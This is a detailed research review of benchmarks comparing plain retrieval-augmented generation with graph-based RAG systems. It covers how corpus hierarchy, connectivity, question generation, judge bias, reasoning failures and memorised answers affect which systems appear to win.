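Xiao and colleagues built their GraphRAG-Bench from 20 textbooks, chosen from more than 100 computer science publications and containing about 7 million words in total. They extracted the text and used each book's outline and page numbers to arrange it in a four-level tree of book, chapter, section and unit of content. Experts then selected and refined 1,018 college-level questions on 16 subjects. The questions are multiple-choice, multiple-select, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank or long-answer.

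Experts wrote a rationale for each question, setting out the concepts involved, how they relate and what to infer at each step. A system has to explain its answer, and a language model compares the explanation with the experts' rationale. One score measures whether both the answer and the reasoning are right. Without textbooks to consult, GPT-4o-mini answered 81.1% of multiple-choice questions correctly but scored only 50.9 on this combined measure.

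A benchmark that checks only answers would have missed this 30-point gap. Guessing doesn't explain all of the gap, because a model can solve a problem in a way the experts didn't write down, and the grading model can make mistakes. As with MuSiQue, a good explanation doesn't prove that the model used it to reach the answer.

The tree seems to matter less than the rationales. The question about the image-recognition network is hard because of the calculation, and a system could answer it without knowing which chapter the rule came from. RAPTOR, the most accurate system in Xiao and colleagues' tests, does organise text as a tree, and they credit its success to the similarity between this structure and that of textbooks. But RAPTOR builds its own tree by grouping similar chunks and summarising each group, so it doesn't use the chapters. It also did worse than plain RAG on the cancer guidelines,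 which Xiang and colleagues had chosen for their hierarchy.

Saouda and colleagues offer somewhat better evidence that levels help. They used a language model to help write 375 questions from two epilepsy textbooks, and two neurologists checked the questions. About 80% need several steps of reasoning. Microsoft's GraphRAG, which summarises nested communities, scored 60.6 out of 100 for correctness. Saouda and colleagues' own system, which sorts the text under a fixed list of medical variables, scored between 60.4 and 61.1. The best system with a flat graph, Fast-GraphRAG, scored 56.9, and plain RAG scored 39.7. The levels therefore added about four points, much less than the 17-point gap between Fast-GraphRAG and plain RAG. Another flat-graph system, LightRAG, did worse than plain RAG, so the details of a system can matter more than whether it has a graph.

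In a further test on Xiang and colleagues' medical questions, Saouda and colleagues gave the language model the names and links from their graph without the passages, and its score fell from 66.8 to 48.0. At least in this system, the hierarchy helped find the right text, and the model then reasoned from that text.

### Questions made from a graph

Xiang and colleagues generated every question from a set of triples, which could give graph-based systems an advantage. No question can depend on a fact that extraction missed. GPT-4.1 probably misses fewer facts than GPT-3.5, which HippoRAG used, but it must miss some. Plain RAG can still retrieve the sentences that state those facts, but doing so can't raise its score on the benchmark.

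Having a language model write the questions can produce a worse test. Earlier tests of graph-based systems often gave the model only the beginning and end of each document to work from. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, tried this method on the first Harry Potter novel. One question was about how to predict box office success, and over half of the entities mentioned in the questions were minor characters from the opening, such as Mr Dursley.

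Zeng and colleagues then randomly picked entities, relations and larger pieces of a graph, and gave them to the model with their source text. The new questions mentioned 64 different entities, up from 11. Forty readers rated how well the book could answer a sample of questions from each set, and the average rating rose from 2.92 to 4.40 out of 5.

Graph-based systems didn't do especially well on questions of this kind. LightRAG's developers had reported that it beat plain RAG on 66.7% of questions about agriculture textbooks, but Zeng and colleagues put the figure at 39.1%, and plain RAG did better overall. Fast-GraphRAG and Microsoft's GraphRAG still beat plain RAG, but by smaller margins than earlier studies had claimed. The new questions can't explain the whole change, because Zeng and colleagues also allowed ties and corrected the judging model's bias toward longer answers and toward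 whichever answer came first. Still, any advantage graph-based systems gained from questions made with a graph was too small to guarantee that they would beat plain RAG.

### Wikipedia's footnotes

*WildGraphBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the hierarchy in Wikipedia itself. An article divides its subject into sections and subsections, and its footnotes cite long and varied sources, such as news stories, blogs and official reports. The benchmark uses those sources as its corpus and the article as the answer key.

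Wang and colleagues chose articles with many references in 12 broad areas, from health to philosophy, and downloaded the pages those articles cite, including menus and other clutter. They split each article into its smallest sections, each with a path such as "Donald Trump > Political Career > Impeachments". A language model rewrote each footnoted sentence as a plain statement, and the team dropped any sentence for which a cited page was missing.

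This gave them 1,197 questions of three types:

- A single-fact question (667) asks for a statement with one source.
- A multi-fact question (191) asks for a statement with several sources. A language model first checked that no single source supported the whole statement.
- A summary question (339) asks for an overview of a section's topic, and the answer key is the full set of statements in that section.

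For summaries, a language model splits the system's answer into statements and matches them with the answer key. If the answer key for a section has ten statements and the system makes eight, two of which match, its recall is 20%, its precision is 25% and its F1 is about 22%.

| System | Single-fact, % correct | Multi-fact, % correct | Summary, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 66.9 | 35.1 | 15.8 |
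| Keyword search (BM25) | 41.4 | 20.9 | 12.7 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 71.5 | 39.3 | 13.4 |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG, using community summaries | 56.5 | 47.6 | 13.8 |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG, using nearby entities | 39.4 | 34.0 | 11.1 |
| LightRAG | 61.3 | 40.8 | 14.6 |
| LinearRAG | 47.5 | 35.6 | 9.7 |
| Fast-GraphRAG | 35.8 | 25.7 | 10.6 |

Microsoft's GraphRAG did best on multi-fact questions when it used its community summaries, with 91 correct answers to plain RAG's 67. That difference is probably real, but the smaller leads of HippoRAG 2 (8 questions) and LightRAG (11 questions) could easily be due to chance.

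Multi-fact questions test whether a system can gather facts, but not whether it can connect them. If one source gives the date a factory opened and another gives the date it closed, a statement of both dates needs both sources. But a system can look up each date separately and list them together. Trivedi and colleagues would call this disconnected reasoning.

Summary questions depend most on Wikipedia's hierarchy, because a good answer has to cover a whole section. Plain RAG did best on them, though every score was low. Wang and colleagues suggest that raw chunks cover more of the material, while graph-based systems lose details when they extract entities and summarise them.

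The scoring also contributes to the low numbers. A true statement from the sources lowers a system's precision if Wikipedia's editors left it out of that section, although Wang and colleagues treat low precision as a sign of invented facts. People with graduate-level education who answered the questions about notable people had lower precision than plain RAG (12.6% compared with 15.3%) but higher recall (38.6% compared with 10.5%).

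The people's F1 of 15.3 can't be compared with plain RAG's 15.8 in the table, because the table's scores combine average precision with average recall, while the scores for separate topics appear to be averages of each question's F1. Plain RAG scored 8.0 on the same topic, about half the people's score.

People also did much better on the multi-fact questions about notable people, answering 71.9% correctly. The size of their lead is unclear because Wang and colleagues give two sets of results for this topic, with the best system scoring 53.1% in one and 37.5% in the other. There are only 32 such questions, so the lead is either 6 questions or 11.

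### Flat text and flattened text

The sources behind Wikipedia's articles are also well connected. Wang and colleagues used LightRAG to build every graph they compared. Graphs of their own texts had an average degree of 3.11, compared with about 1.9 for Xiang and colleagues' texts.

Wikipedia also groups its articles into categories and subcategories. Khodadad and colleagues found HotpotQA's chemistry questions by starting from Wikipedia's Chemistry category and working down through up to three levels of subcategories, but the questions don't use this hierarchy. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA also kept only the opening of each article and discarded its sections before anyone wrote a question.

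Whether a benchmark captures hierarchy depends on how its designers use the text, and this is even clearer with textbooks. Xiang and colleagues say that UltraDomain, which consists largely of textbooks, fails to capture the hierarchies of its subjects. Xiao and colleagues, however, chose textbooks for their hierarchy and recovered it from the books' outlines.

Designers can also build levels into the questions. *HiEviDR-Bench* (2026) uses Wikipedia and RAG research papers, and arranges evidence under intermediate points that lead to a conclusion. Its easy tasks have two layers of reasoning and its hard ones have up to four. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider most earlier benchmarks too simple, so in *M³GQA* they sample trees from a graph to write questions that involve several entities.

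The complaint applies better to news. A collection of news articles has no table of contents, and Tang and Yang could connect theirs only through shared names and topics. But the web pages in WildGraphBench include news stories that Wikipedia's editors had already sorted under headings, so news can get a hierarchy from the Wikipedia articles that cite it.

WildGraphBench doesn't show that systems can reason over such a hierarchy, because it gives them only the cited pages and keeps the headings for the answer key. A more direct test would run the same system on the same questions with and without the headings. If the headings made no difference, the questions wouldn't need the hierarchy.

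## Whether better-connected corpora change which systems win

If sparse, flat text hides what graph-based RAG can do, then graph-based systems should have a bigger lead over plain RAG on a better-connected corpus than on Wikipedia or news:

$$\left(S_{\text{graph}} - S_{\text{plain}}\right)_{\text{connected}} \;>\; \left(S_{\text{graph}} - S_{\text{plain}}\right)_{\text{generic}}$$

S is a system's score on multi-hop questions. The prediction is about leads because raw scores also depend on how hard each set of questions is. The lead should grow much less on single-fact questions, since answering them doesn't require following links.

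Xiang and colleagues report results for their corpora of novels and cancer guidelines but not for the older benchmarks, so results for those benchmarks have to come from other studies.

### Plain and graph-based RAG on Wikipedia and news

Zhou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *In-depth Analysis of Graph-based RAG in a Unified Framework*, rebuilt 12 graph-based methods and gave them all the same language model, Llama-3-8B. They counted a response as right if it contained the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of right responses for some of these methods.

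| System | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | MultiHop-RAG (news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B without documents | 35.5 | 1.8 | 49.0 |
| Plain RAG | 50.8 | 17.2 | 50.6 |
| HippoRAG | 50.3 | 17.0 | 53.8 |
| Fast-GraphRAG | 43.2 | 13.6 | 52.9 |
| LightRAG | 35.6 | 11.0 | 50.3 |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG, local search | 33.1 | 12.5 | 55.4 |
| RAPTOR | 55.3 | 24.1 | 56.1 |

Local search starts from entities that resemble the question. Microsoft's GraphRAG also has a global search, which answers from community summaries alone.

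On the two Wikipedia benchmarks, only RAPTOR clearly beat plain RAG. RAPTOR's tree doesn't link entities, so its success is weak evidence that following relations helps. HippoRAG, which does follow relations, scored about the same as plain RAG. On the news articles, 5 of the 11 methods tested beat plain RAG, by 2 to 5 points. But plain RAG scored only 1.6 points more than the model did without documents, probably because many of the answers are "yes" or "no" and easy to guess.

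Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, got a different result for Microsoft's system on HotpotQA. With Llama 3.1 70B, its local search scored 64.6 F1 and plain RAG scored 63.9, whereas Zhou and colleagues had local search 18 points behind. The studies used different models and scoring methods, and may also have retrieved very different amounts of text. Because a system's lead can change by nearly 20 points between two studies of the same benchmark, it is risky to compare a lead on Wikipedia from one study with a lead on novels from another.

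On the news articles, local search scored 71.2% and plain RAG 65.8%. Questions about the order of events account for 5.3 points of this 5.4-point lead. They make up 23% of the benchmark, and local search scored 49.1% on them, compared with 25.7% for plain RAG. Its gains and losses on the other question types roughly cancel out.

But local search also gave the model far more to read than plain RAG did, 9,770 tokens per question compared with 3,631. When Han and colleagues let plain RAG retrieve about as much text, its score rose to 71.0%, almost level with local search. It was still 5 points behind on questions about the order of events but 4 points ahead on inference questions. Using GPT-4o to extract the graph, instead of the smaller GPT-4o-mini, raised local search to 75.1% with the 70-billion-parameter model but didn't improve it with an 8-billion-parameter one.

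### Two figures that changed in the retelling

Xiang and colleagues use both studies to introduce their own benchmark. They cite Zhou and colleagues as finding that graph retrieval improves "reasoning depth" on HotpotQA by 4.5%. That figure seems to be RAPTOR's 4.5-point lead in accuracy, which doesn't measure depth and doesn't come from following links. Zhou and colleagues also classify HotpotQA as a simple dataset, meaning that its questions need one or two chunks and no reasoning.

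They cite Han and colleagues for a 13.4% loss of accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of single-hop questions. The closest match in Han and colleagues' results is the precision of global search with the larger model, which was 13.4 points below plain RAG's. But global search keeps only high-level summaries, so it is a poor choice for questions about details. Local search was only 2 to 3 points of F1 behind plain RAG.

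They also mention a 16.6% drop on "time-sensitive queries". The closest equivalent in Han and colleagues' main results is the set of news questions about the order of events. Local search scored 19.9 points higher than plain RAG on those questions with the smaller model and 23.3 points higher with the larger one.

Excluding these figures, systems that follow links between entities match plain RAG or do worse on Wikipedia. On news, some of them have a small lead, which may come from retrieving more text.

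### Novels and cancer guidelines

Xiang and colleagues measure accuracy in a more complicated way than the percentage of right answers. They break each answer into statements, check these against a reference answer, and combine the result with a measure of how similar the two texts are in meaning:

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.75 \times \text{factual F1} + 0.25 \times \text{semantic similarity}$$

Factual F1 falls when an answer leaves out a statement from the reference or adds one that isn't in it, so a score of 43 doesn't mean that a system got 43% of the questions right.

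The table gives their results with GPT-4o-mini. Plain RAG includes a reranking step, in which a second model reorders the retrieved chunks.

| System | Novels, fact retrieval | Novels, complex reasoning | Guidelines, fact retrieval | Guidelines, complex reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 60.9 | 42.9 | 64.7 | 58.6 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 60.1 | 53.4 | 66.3 | 62.0 |
| Fast-GraphRAG | 57.0 | 48.6 | 60.9 | 61.7 |
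| LightRAG | 58.6 | 49.1 | 63.3 | 61.3 |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG, local search | 49.3 | 50.9 | 38.6 | 47.0 |
| HippoRAG | 52.9 | 38.5 | 56.1 | 55.9 |
| RAPTOR | 49.3 | 38.6 | 54.1 | 53.2 |

HippoRAG 2's results on the novels fit the prediction. It is level with plain RAG on fact retrieval and more than 10 points ahead on complex reasoning. Its input is only slightly longer, at about 1,000 tokens per question compared with 900 for plain RAG. Of the 11 graph-based configurations that Xiang and colleagues tested, 8 beat plain RAG on complex questions about the novels.

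The guidelines are less favourable. HippoRAG 2's lead on complex reasoning is only 3.3 points, and just 3 of the 11 configurations beat plain RAG. This is awkward for the claim about hierarchy, because Xiang and colleagues chose the guidelines for their explicit structure and the novels for their lack of it. Connectivity seems to explain the pattern better, since the novels had about twice the guidelines' average degree in the corpus comparison. (All five graph-based systems in their other comparison found the guidelines better connected, so even this explanation depends on who counts.)

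Neither explanation holds up well when a different model writes the answers. Xiang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. The next table shows HippoRAG 2's lead over plain RAG.

| Model writing the answers | Novels, fact retrieval | Novels, complex reasoning | Guidelines, fact retrieval | Guidelines, complex reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.8 | +10.5 | +1.6 | +3.3 |
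| Qwen2.5-14B | +8.1 | +8.1 | +6.9 | +8.0 |

With Qwen, the lead is the same on both corpora. It is also about as large for simple facts as for complex reasoning, which is hard to explain if the benefit comes from following links. Xiang and colleagues ran six configurations with both models. With GPT-4o-mini, five of them beat plain RAG on complex questions about the novels, and three did on the guidelines. With Qwen, the counts reversed to three on the novels and five on the guidelines.

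Some of these differences are probably noise. Xiang and colleagues report scores of 64.1 and 62.6 in separate experiments for HippoRAG 2 with Qwen2.5-14B on complex questions about the guidelines. A difference of a point or two between systems therefore means little, but a 10-point lead is less likely to be due to chance.

### More evidence, lower scores

A graph is supposed to help by finding connected evidence that plain RAG misses. Xiang and colleagues also measured evidence recall, the share of necessary facts that the retrieved text supports. Evidence recall doesn't follow accuracy very closely.

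For complex questions about the guidelines, plain RAG retrieved 86.5% of the evidence and HippoRAG 2 retrieved 77.0%, yet HippoRAG 2 gave better answers. On the novels, HippoRAG 2 retrieved more than plain RAG, 69.8% to 64.5%. The original HippoRAG retrieved 87.9%, but its answers scored 4 points below plain RAG's.

Differences in answer length could explain part of this. When asked to summarize the novels, plain RAG covered 83.6% of the reference evidence and HippoRAG 2 covered 70.8%, but plain RAG's accuracy was 13 points lower. On complex questions, plain RAG's answers also had less than half as much word overlap with the reference answers. Longer answers from plain RAG could explain both results, because extra statements lower the accuracy score even when they are true. If plain RAG did write longer answers, some of HippoRAG 2's lead comes from its brevity. Asking every system for answers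 of the same length would test this.

### A misplaced row in the corpus-size test

Xiang and colleagues also tested whether plain RAG gets worse as the corpus grows. They compared it with HippoRAG 2 on about 56,000 tokens of the novels (roughly one book), on 603,000, and on the full 1.1 million. In the published results, plain RAG's accuracy on complex reasoning falls from 58.6 to 43.2, while HippoRAG 2's hardly changes. They conclude that similarity search picks up more irrelevant text in a larger corpus and that HippoRAG 2's graph filters it out.

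However, plain RAG's scores for the smallest corpus are almost certainly a copying error. The four scores, 64.73, 58.64, 65.75 and 60.61, are identical to its scores on the medical guidelines in the main results, whereas HippoRAG 2's scores for the smallest corpus correctly match its main results for the novels. If plain RAG's scores were right, it would beat HippoRAG 2 on all four tasks for a single novel, which contradicts the main results on three of them. The scores are still there in a version of the paper that cites work from 2026.

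Putting in plain RAG's main result for the novels removes the collapse:

| Size of corpus, in tokens | HippoRAG 2 | Plain RAG, as published | Plain RAG, with its score for the novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56,000 | 53.4 | 58.6 | 42.9 |
| 603,000 | 56.7 | 41.3 | 41.3 |
| 1,132,000 | 54.3 | 43.2 | 43.2 |

HippoRAG 2's lead is then 10 points on the smallest corpus, 15 on the middle one and 11 on the largest, with no clear trend. Even with this correction, the experiment may still be unreliable. With the same substitution, plain RAG's accuracy on summaries would rise from 51.3 to 62.1 when the corpus grows to 603,000 tokens. A larger corpus shouldn't improve summaries that much, so something else may also have changed between the runs.

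### Textbooks, by type of question

Graph-based systems have much smaller leads on the textbook benchmark from Xiao and colleagues. All the systems used GPT-4o-mini, and the scores are out of 100.

| System | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple-choice | Multiple-select | True-or-false | Open-ended | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini without textbooks | 74.3 | 81.1 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 52.2 | 70.7 |
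| Keyword search (BM25) | 74.3 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 84.5 | 50.0 | 71.7 |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG | 75.2 | 81.6 | 77.5 | 80.7 | 52.4 | 72.5 |
| HippoRAG | 70.5 | 80.2 | 74.3 | 81.7 | 56.1 | 72.6 |
| RAPTOR | 76.7 | 80.7 | 77.5 | 82.3 | 54.8 | 73.6 |

Retrieval made little difference overall. The best graph-based system scored 2.9 points higher than the model alone and 1.9 higher than keyword search. The type of question mattered more. Keyword search beat all nine graph-based systems on true-or-false questions, while HippoRAG scored 6 points higher than keyword search on open-ended ones. On multiple-choice questions, only Microsoft's GraphRAG beat the model alone, and only by half a point. Xiao and colleagues suggest that loosely related passages cause the model to miss questions it could answer without them. All nine graph-based systems made the model less accurate in mathematics.

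They also conclude that graph-based RAG greatly improves reasoning. On the combined score for answers and explanations, the model alone got 39.8, keyword search got 44.2, and RAPTOR got the highest score, 45.5. Keyword search, which uses no graph, therefore achieved about three quarters of RAPTOR's improvement over the model alone, and only three of the nine graph-based systems beat it.

Both of the study's baselines match words instead of embeddings, so it doesn't test plain RAG in the usual sense. It can show that graphs slightly outperform keyword search on this corpus, but not whether they outperform plain RAG.

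### Separating the corpus from the questions

Xiang and colleagues changed the corpus and the questions at the same time. Their questions came from a graph of the text, while crowd workers wrote HotpotQA's questions. Either change could explain a bigger lead for graph-based systems.

Asking different questions about the same kind of text can separate the effect of the text from the effect of the questions. Han and colleagues did this using Llama 3.1 8B on NovelQA, an older benchmark about novels. On its multi-hop questions, plain RAG scored 47.3%, HippoRAG 2 scored 47.8% and Microsoft's local search scored 47.0%. If well-connected text were enough to give graph-based systems an advantage, they should have clearly outscored plain RAG here.

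However, most of these questions may not suit a graph. The published percentages imply that 374 of the 602 multi-hop questions belong to a category called "times", which seems to be about how often something happens. To answer such a question, a system has to find every occurrence, and following a chain of relations doesn't help much. Even without these questions, plain RAG did better than the graph-based systems, answering 158 of the remaining 228 correctly, while the two graph-based systems answered 149 each.

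Results on WildGraphBench, the benchmark built from Wikipedia's cited sources, suggest the same. The graphs built from it had a higher average degree than those the same tool built from the novels and guidelines. Yet HippoRAG 2's lead over plain RAG was no larger on questions that needed several sources (4.2 points) than on those that needed one (4.6 points).

The opposite approach is to keep the questions the same and change the corpus. Nishida, Munne and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting GraphRAG*, created a suitable pair of datasets, one from biomedical abstracts and one from encyclopedia articles. Both use the same three types of question:

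- A neighbourhood question needs one relation, such as which platforms a video game came out on.
- An intersection question asks what two entities have in common, such as a team that two baseball players both played for.
- A multi-hop question follows a chain. The encyclopedia set asks what the sibling of Emily Brontë wrote, and the biomedical set asks which chemicals cause the diseases that the drug clonazepam also causes.

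People had already marked the correct triples in both corpora, so researchers can compare a system that uses a perfect graph with one that has to extract its own. Nishida and colleagues used the datasets to compare designs of graph-based RAG and found that the accuracy and coverage of the extracted triples can limit every later step. Small models trained for extraction gave cleaner triples than a large model with a few examples in its prompt. A well-connected text therefore helps a system little if it can't extract the connections. Han and colleagues saw the same problem in HotpotQA, where only 65.8% of the correct answers were entities in the graph they extracted.

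More recent tests on other material have also given graph-based systems modest leads. In a later version of their study, Han and colleagues added LongBench-v2, which tests reasoning over long documents, and LoCoMo, which tests memory of long conversations. On LongBench-v2, HippoRAG 2 beat plain RAG by 40.3% to 35.1% when the evidence was in several documents, but lost by 33.8% to 37.5% when it was in one. Supporters of graphs would expect this pattern, but judging by the percentages, each gap is only three or four questions. On LoCoMo questions that spanned several conversations, HippoRAG 2 scored 0.361 and plain RAG 0.336. Including the tokens needed to build the graph, HippoRAG 2 used nearly seven times as many as plain RAG on LongBench-v2 and three and a half times as many on LoCoMo.

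### When a language model picks the winner

Many comparisons of plain and graph-based RAG use a language model to judge which of two answers is better. Zeng and colleagues had already found that such judges prefer longer answers and are influenced by the order of the answers. Han and colleagues measured the effect of order on meeting summaries by showing a judge the same two summaries in both orders.

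GPT-4o picked Microsoft's local search summary as more comprehensive 97% of the time when the two summaries were shown in one order and 12% of the time when the order was reversed. On average, local search won 54% of the time, a slight lead over plain RAG. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the figures were 44% and 12%, an average of 28%, so plain RAG won easily. The percentages are all consistent with a sample of just 34 pairs, but sampling error can't explain the gap between GPT-4o's two results, because the summaries were the same both times.

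The ranking also depends on the criterion. Both judges rated plain RAG more comprehensive than global search but less diverse. When Han and colleagues instead compared the summaries with human-written ones, plain RAG had more word overlap with them than either local or global search. Edge and colleagues' original evaluation of Microsoft's GraphRAG had favoured global search, but it used a judge without reference answers, and its questions were about whole collections of documents.

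The two GraphRAG-Bench sets score each answer separately against a reference, so the order of answers doesn't affect the scores, but a preference for a particular length or style may still do so. Xiao and colleagues' multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are safer because they need no judge. The graph-based systems had little or no advantage on those questions.

### Failing with the answer already retrieved

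Generic benchmarks could still test multi-hop reasoning even if they don't favour graph-based systems. One way to find out is to give a model text that contains the answer and see how often it fails.

In *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG*, Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo (2026) ran KET-RAG on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks and checked whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in the retrieved text, which was usually about 10,000 tokens long. KET-RAG is a cheaper alternative to Microsoft's GraphRAG and combines a graph with keyword and similarity search.

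| | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with the answer in the retrieved text | 90.8% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Right answers, Llama 8B | 67.0% | 23.6% | 31.4% |
| Share of its errors where the text had the answer | 84% | 73% | 80% |
| Right answers, Llama 70B | 78.0% | 35.2% | 48.8% |
| Right answers, Llama 70B with a structured prompt | 80.2% | 43.8% | 61.0% |
| Share of its errors where the text had the answer | 74% | 64% | 69% |

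Zarrinkia and colleagues call an error a reasoning failure if the retrieved text contained the answer. This can count search failures as reasoning failures, because the text can contain the answer without the facts that lead to it. For example, a passage about Portuguese trams could contain the answer "Lisbon" without helping a system find out where Alhandra was born. They also tried a stricter check that required the text to contain every entity needed to work out the answer. Coverage fell to 66.0% on MuSiQue and 69.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but reasoning failures were still the main type of error in five of the six combinations of benchmark and model.

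The smaller model answered "I don't know" to 52.0% of the MuSiQue questions, which accounts for about two thirds of its errors. Some of those refusals may reflect caution more than an inability to reason. When the model was prompted to break each question into simpler ones, its refusal rate fell by 23 percentage points and its accuracy rose by 13, so it could have answered at least some of the questions it had refused.

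The structured prompt in the table has the model write the question as a chain of triples with blanks, then fill in each blank from the text. For the question "Which river does the river fed by Paradise Creek flow into?", the model first looks for the river that Paradise Creek feeds, then for the river that this one feeds. The retrieved text was the same with and without this prompt, so the improvement must come from how the model used that text. The larger model gained 12.2 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 8.6 on MuSiQue, but only 2.2 on HotpotQA. The first two benchmarks therefore measure something beyond retrieval, at least for these models. HotpotQA measures less of it, as expected given its shortcuts.

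These tests partly measure how well a model finds facts in a long text, as well as how well it combines them. Zarrinkia and colleagues also cut the retrieved text to about 4,000 tokens, keeping mainly what was close to the question's entities in the graph. With the ordinary prompt, this raised the larger model's accuracy by an average of 3.5 points, so some of its failures must have come from the length of the text.

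In other error analyses, retrieval accounts for more of the errors. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* and *PRISM* both check for the supporting passages, whereas Zarrinkia and colleagues' main check is only for the answer. *PRISM* (2025) uses language-model agents to retrieve evidence. Its system had found all the evidence for 37% of the questions it got wrong on HotpotQA, 33% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 53% on MuSiQue. In *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026), the A-RAG system got 551 MuSiQue questions wrong, and in 69.3% of these cases it had failed to retrieve a supporting passage.

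The two kinds of count are compatible because they classify the same error differently. If a system retrieves the passage with the answer but misses the one that leads to it, Zarrinkia and colleagues' main check classifies the error as a reasoning failure, while the stricter checks classify it as a retrieval failure.

Finding more of the evidence also doesn't guarantee better answers. ExecutionRAG, the system introduced in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, reduced errors from missing evidence from 382 to 234, but total errors fell only from 551 to 533. The two drops differ partly because the paper counts an error as a reasoning error if ExecutionRAG settles on a fact before it has all the evidence, even though a passage is missing.

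The best current models probably make fewer mistakes with the text they are given, so a larger share of their remaining errors would come from the search. The comparisons by Zhou, Han, Xiang, Xiao, Zarrinkia and their colleagues mostly or entirely used models from 2024 to write the answers. On MuSiQue, Llama 70B got 35.2% of questions right with KET-RAG's retrieved text, whereas the top five models in Sánchez and colleagues' October 2026 test got well over half exactly right. The scores aren't directly comparable, because those five models read a fixed set of passages for each question.

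## Answers the model already knows

A language model that has memorized an answer gets the question right regardless of what the search step finds. On a benchmark full of such questions, a good retriever and a bad one would score about the same, and a high score wouldn't show that the system had looked anything up. Xiao and colleagues raised this objection to HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA.

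### Four kinds of contamination

People use "contamination" for several different problems:

- The model saw the benchmark's questions and answers in training. It could then repeat an answer while knowing nothing about the subject.
- The model saw the source text in training. If it has read Wikipedia's article on Alhandra, it may know where he was born without ever having met the question.
- The developers tuned the system on the benchmark's own training questions. This is normal practice, but the system can pick up facts that come back in the test.
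- The system found the benchmark online during the test. An agent with access to the whole web may land on a page that lists the questions with their answers.

The model has almost certainly seen the source text of any benchmark built on Wikipedia. It is harder to find out whether it saw the questions, because most developers don't publish their training data. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, built a search engine for 46 terabytes of text, mostly from the web, and searched it for items from 24 benchmarks. They cut each item into overlapping 50-character strings and called the item "dirty" if at least 80% of its strings appeared in the text. In one 17-terabyte collection of filtered web pages, 27.7% of the questions they sampled from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, were dirty. Across all the benchmarks, most dirty items in that collection appeared together with the correct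 answer.

For SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia, the search covered the passages instead of the questions, and 40.1% were dirty. Unlike the MMLU figure, which measures leaked questions, the SQuAD figure therefore measures leaked source text. Exact search probably misses a lot, since it found only 2.8% of the SQuAD passages in the Pile, an older collection that includes a copy of English Wikipedia. The 24 benchmarks searched did not include any of the three multi-hop benchmarks.

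Mistakes in a benchmark can also help tell leaked questions from leaked articles. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 older datasets and found that only 57% of the answers were right on average. One question asks when Michael Jordan returned to the NBA. The official answer is 1984, the year of his debut, but he returned in 1995. A model that answers "1984" from memory has quite possibly seen the answer key, since an article about Jordan would have pointed it to 1995.

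Tuning can have a large effect, as it did for the one-paragraph model that reached 85.1 F1 on a random split of MuSiQue.

*iAGENTBENCH* (Dammu, Roosta and colleagues, 2026) mentions that agents can find benchmark content online and copy the answers. This risk applies only to systems that search the live web, and most comparisons of plain and graph-based RAG use a fixed corpus.

### The closed-book test

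The simplest check for memory is to ask the questions without supplying any documents. A closed-book score also makes it possible to calculate the gain from retrieval:

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with documents} - \text{accuracy without documents}$$

Two systems can have similar scores but gain very different amounts from retrieval. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) includes results for two models on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-search questions. Each score is the percentage of questions the model got right at least once in four attempts.

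| | MiniMax M2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 44.5 | 20.4 |
| With tools | 73.0 | 69.8 |
| Gain | 28.5 | 49.4 |
| Gain as a share of what was left to gain | 51% | 62% |

MiniMax scored slightly higher with tools, but it achieved well over half of that score without searching. The last row adjusts for the smaller room for improvement in models with high closed-book scores. DeepSeek still comes out ahead after this adjustment, though by less.

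A small gain from retrieval may be due to poor search rather than a contaminated benchmark. Zhang and colleagues wrote new questions from Wikidata, and GPT-4o answered 54.2% of them without retrieval. Three systems that used GPT-4o to search a graph of facts scored only 59% to 60%. GPT-4o scored 84.9% when given the right facts, so retrieval could have added about 31 points, but these systems added only five or six.

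*Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* compares a model's closed-book score, obtained without documents, with its score when given the correct documents. It defines a benchmark as valid if the closed-book score is low and the gain from the documents is large.

### Scores without documents

The table shows recent closed-book scores, in percent. GRASP and LastingBench count only exact matches, so their figures are probably lower than they would be under more lenient scoring.

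| Model | Source | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks* | 50.0 | 62.9 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks* | 45.9 | 38.6 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Dammu and colleagues | 57.4 | | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | *GRASP* | 39.5 | 39.6 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o | *LastingBench* | 41 | 35 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | *LastingBench* | 39 | 33 | 17 |

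The first two rows come from samples of 74 and 70 questions, so each figure could be off by about 11 points. (The paper's tables label the second benchmark "WikiHop", which is the name of an older dataset.) The leading models of late 2026 have probably memorized more than any model in the table.

Some of these answers must be guesses. Gemini 3 Flash scored 53.2 F1 on HotpotQA, 49.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 29.1 on MuSiQue, about 34, 22 and 25 points above Trivedi and colleagues' question-only models from 2021. Those models were much smaller and did best on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and much of their success probably came from learning what kind of answer was likely. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that memory helps most on HotpotQA and that 2WikiMultiHopQA is easier to guess.

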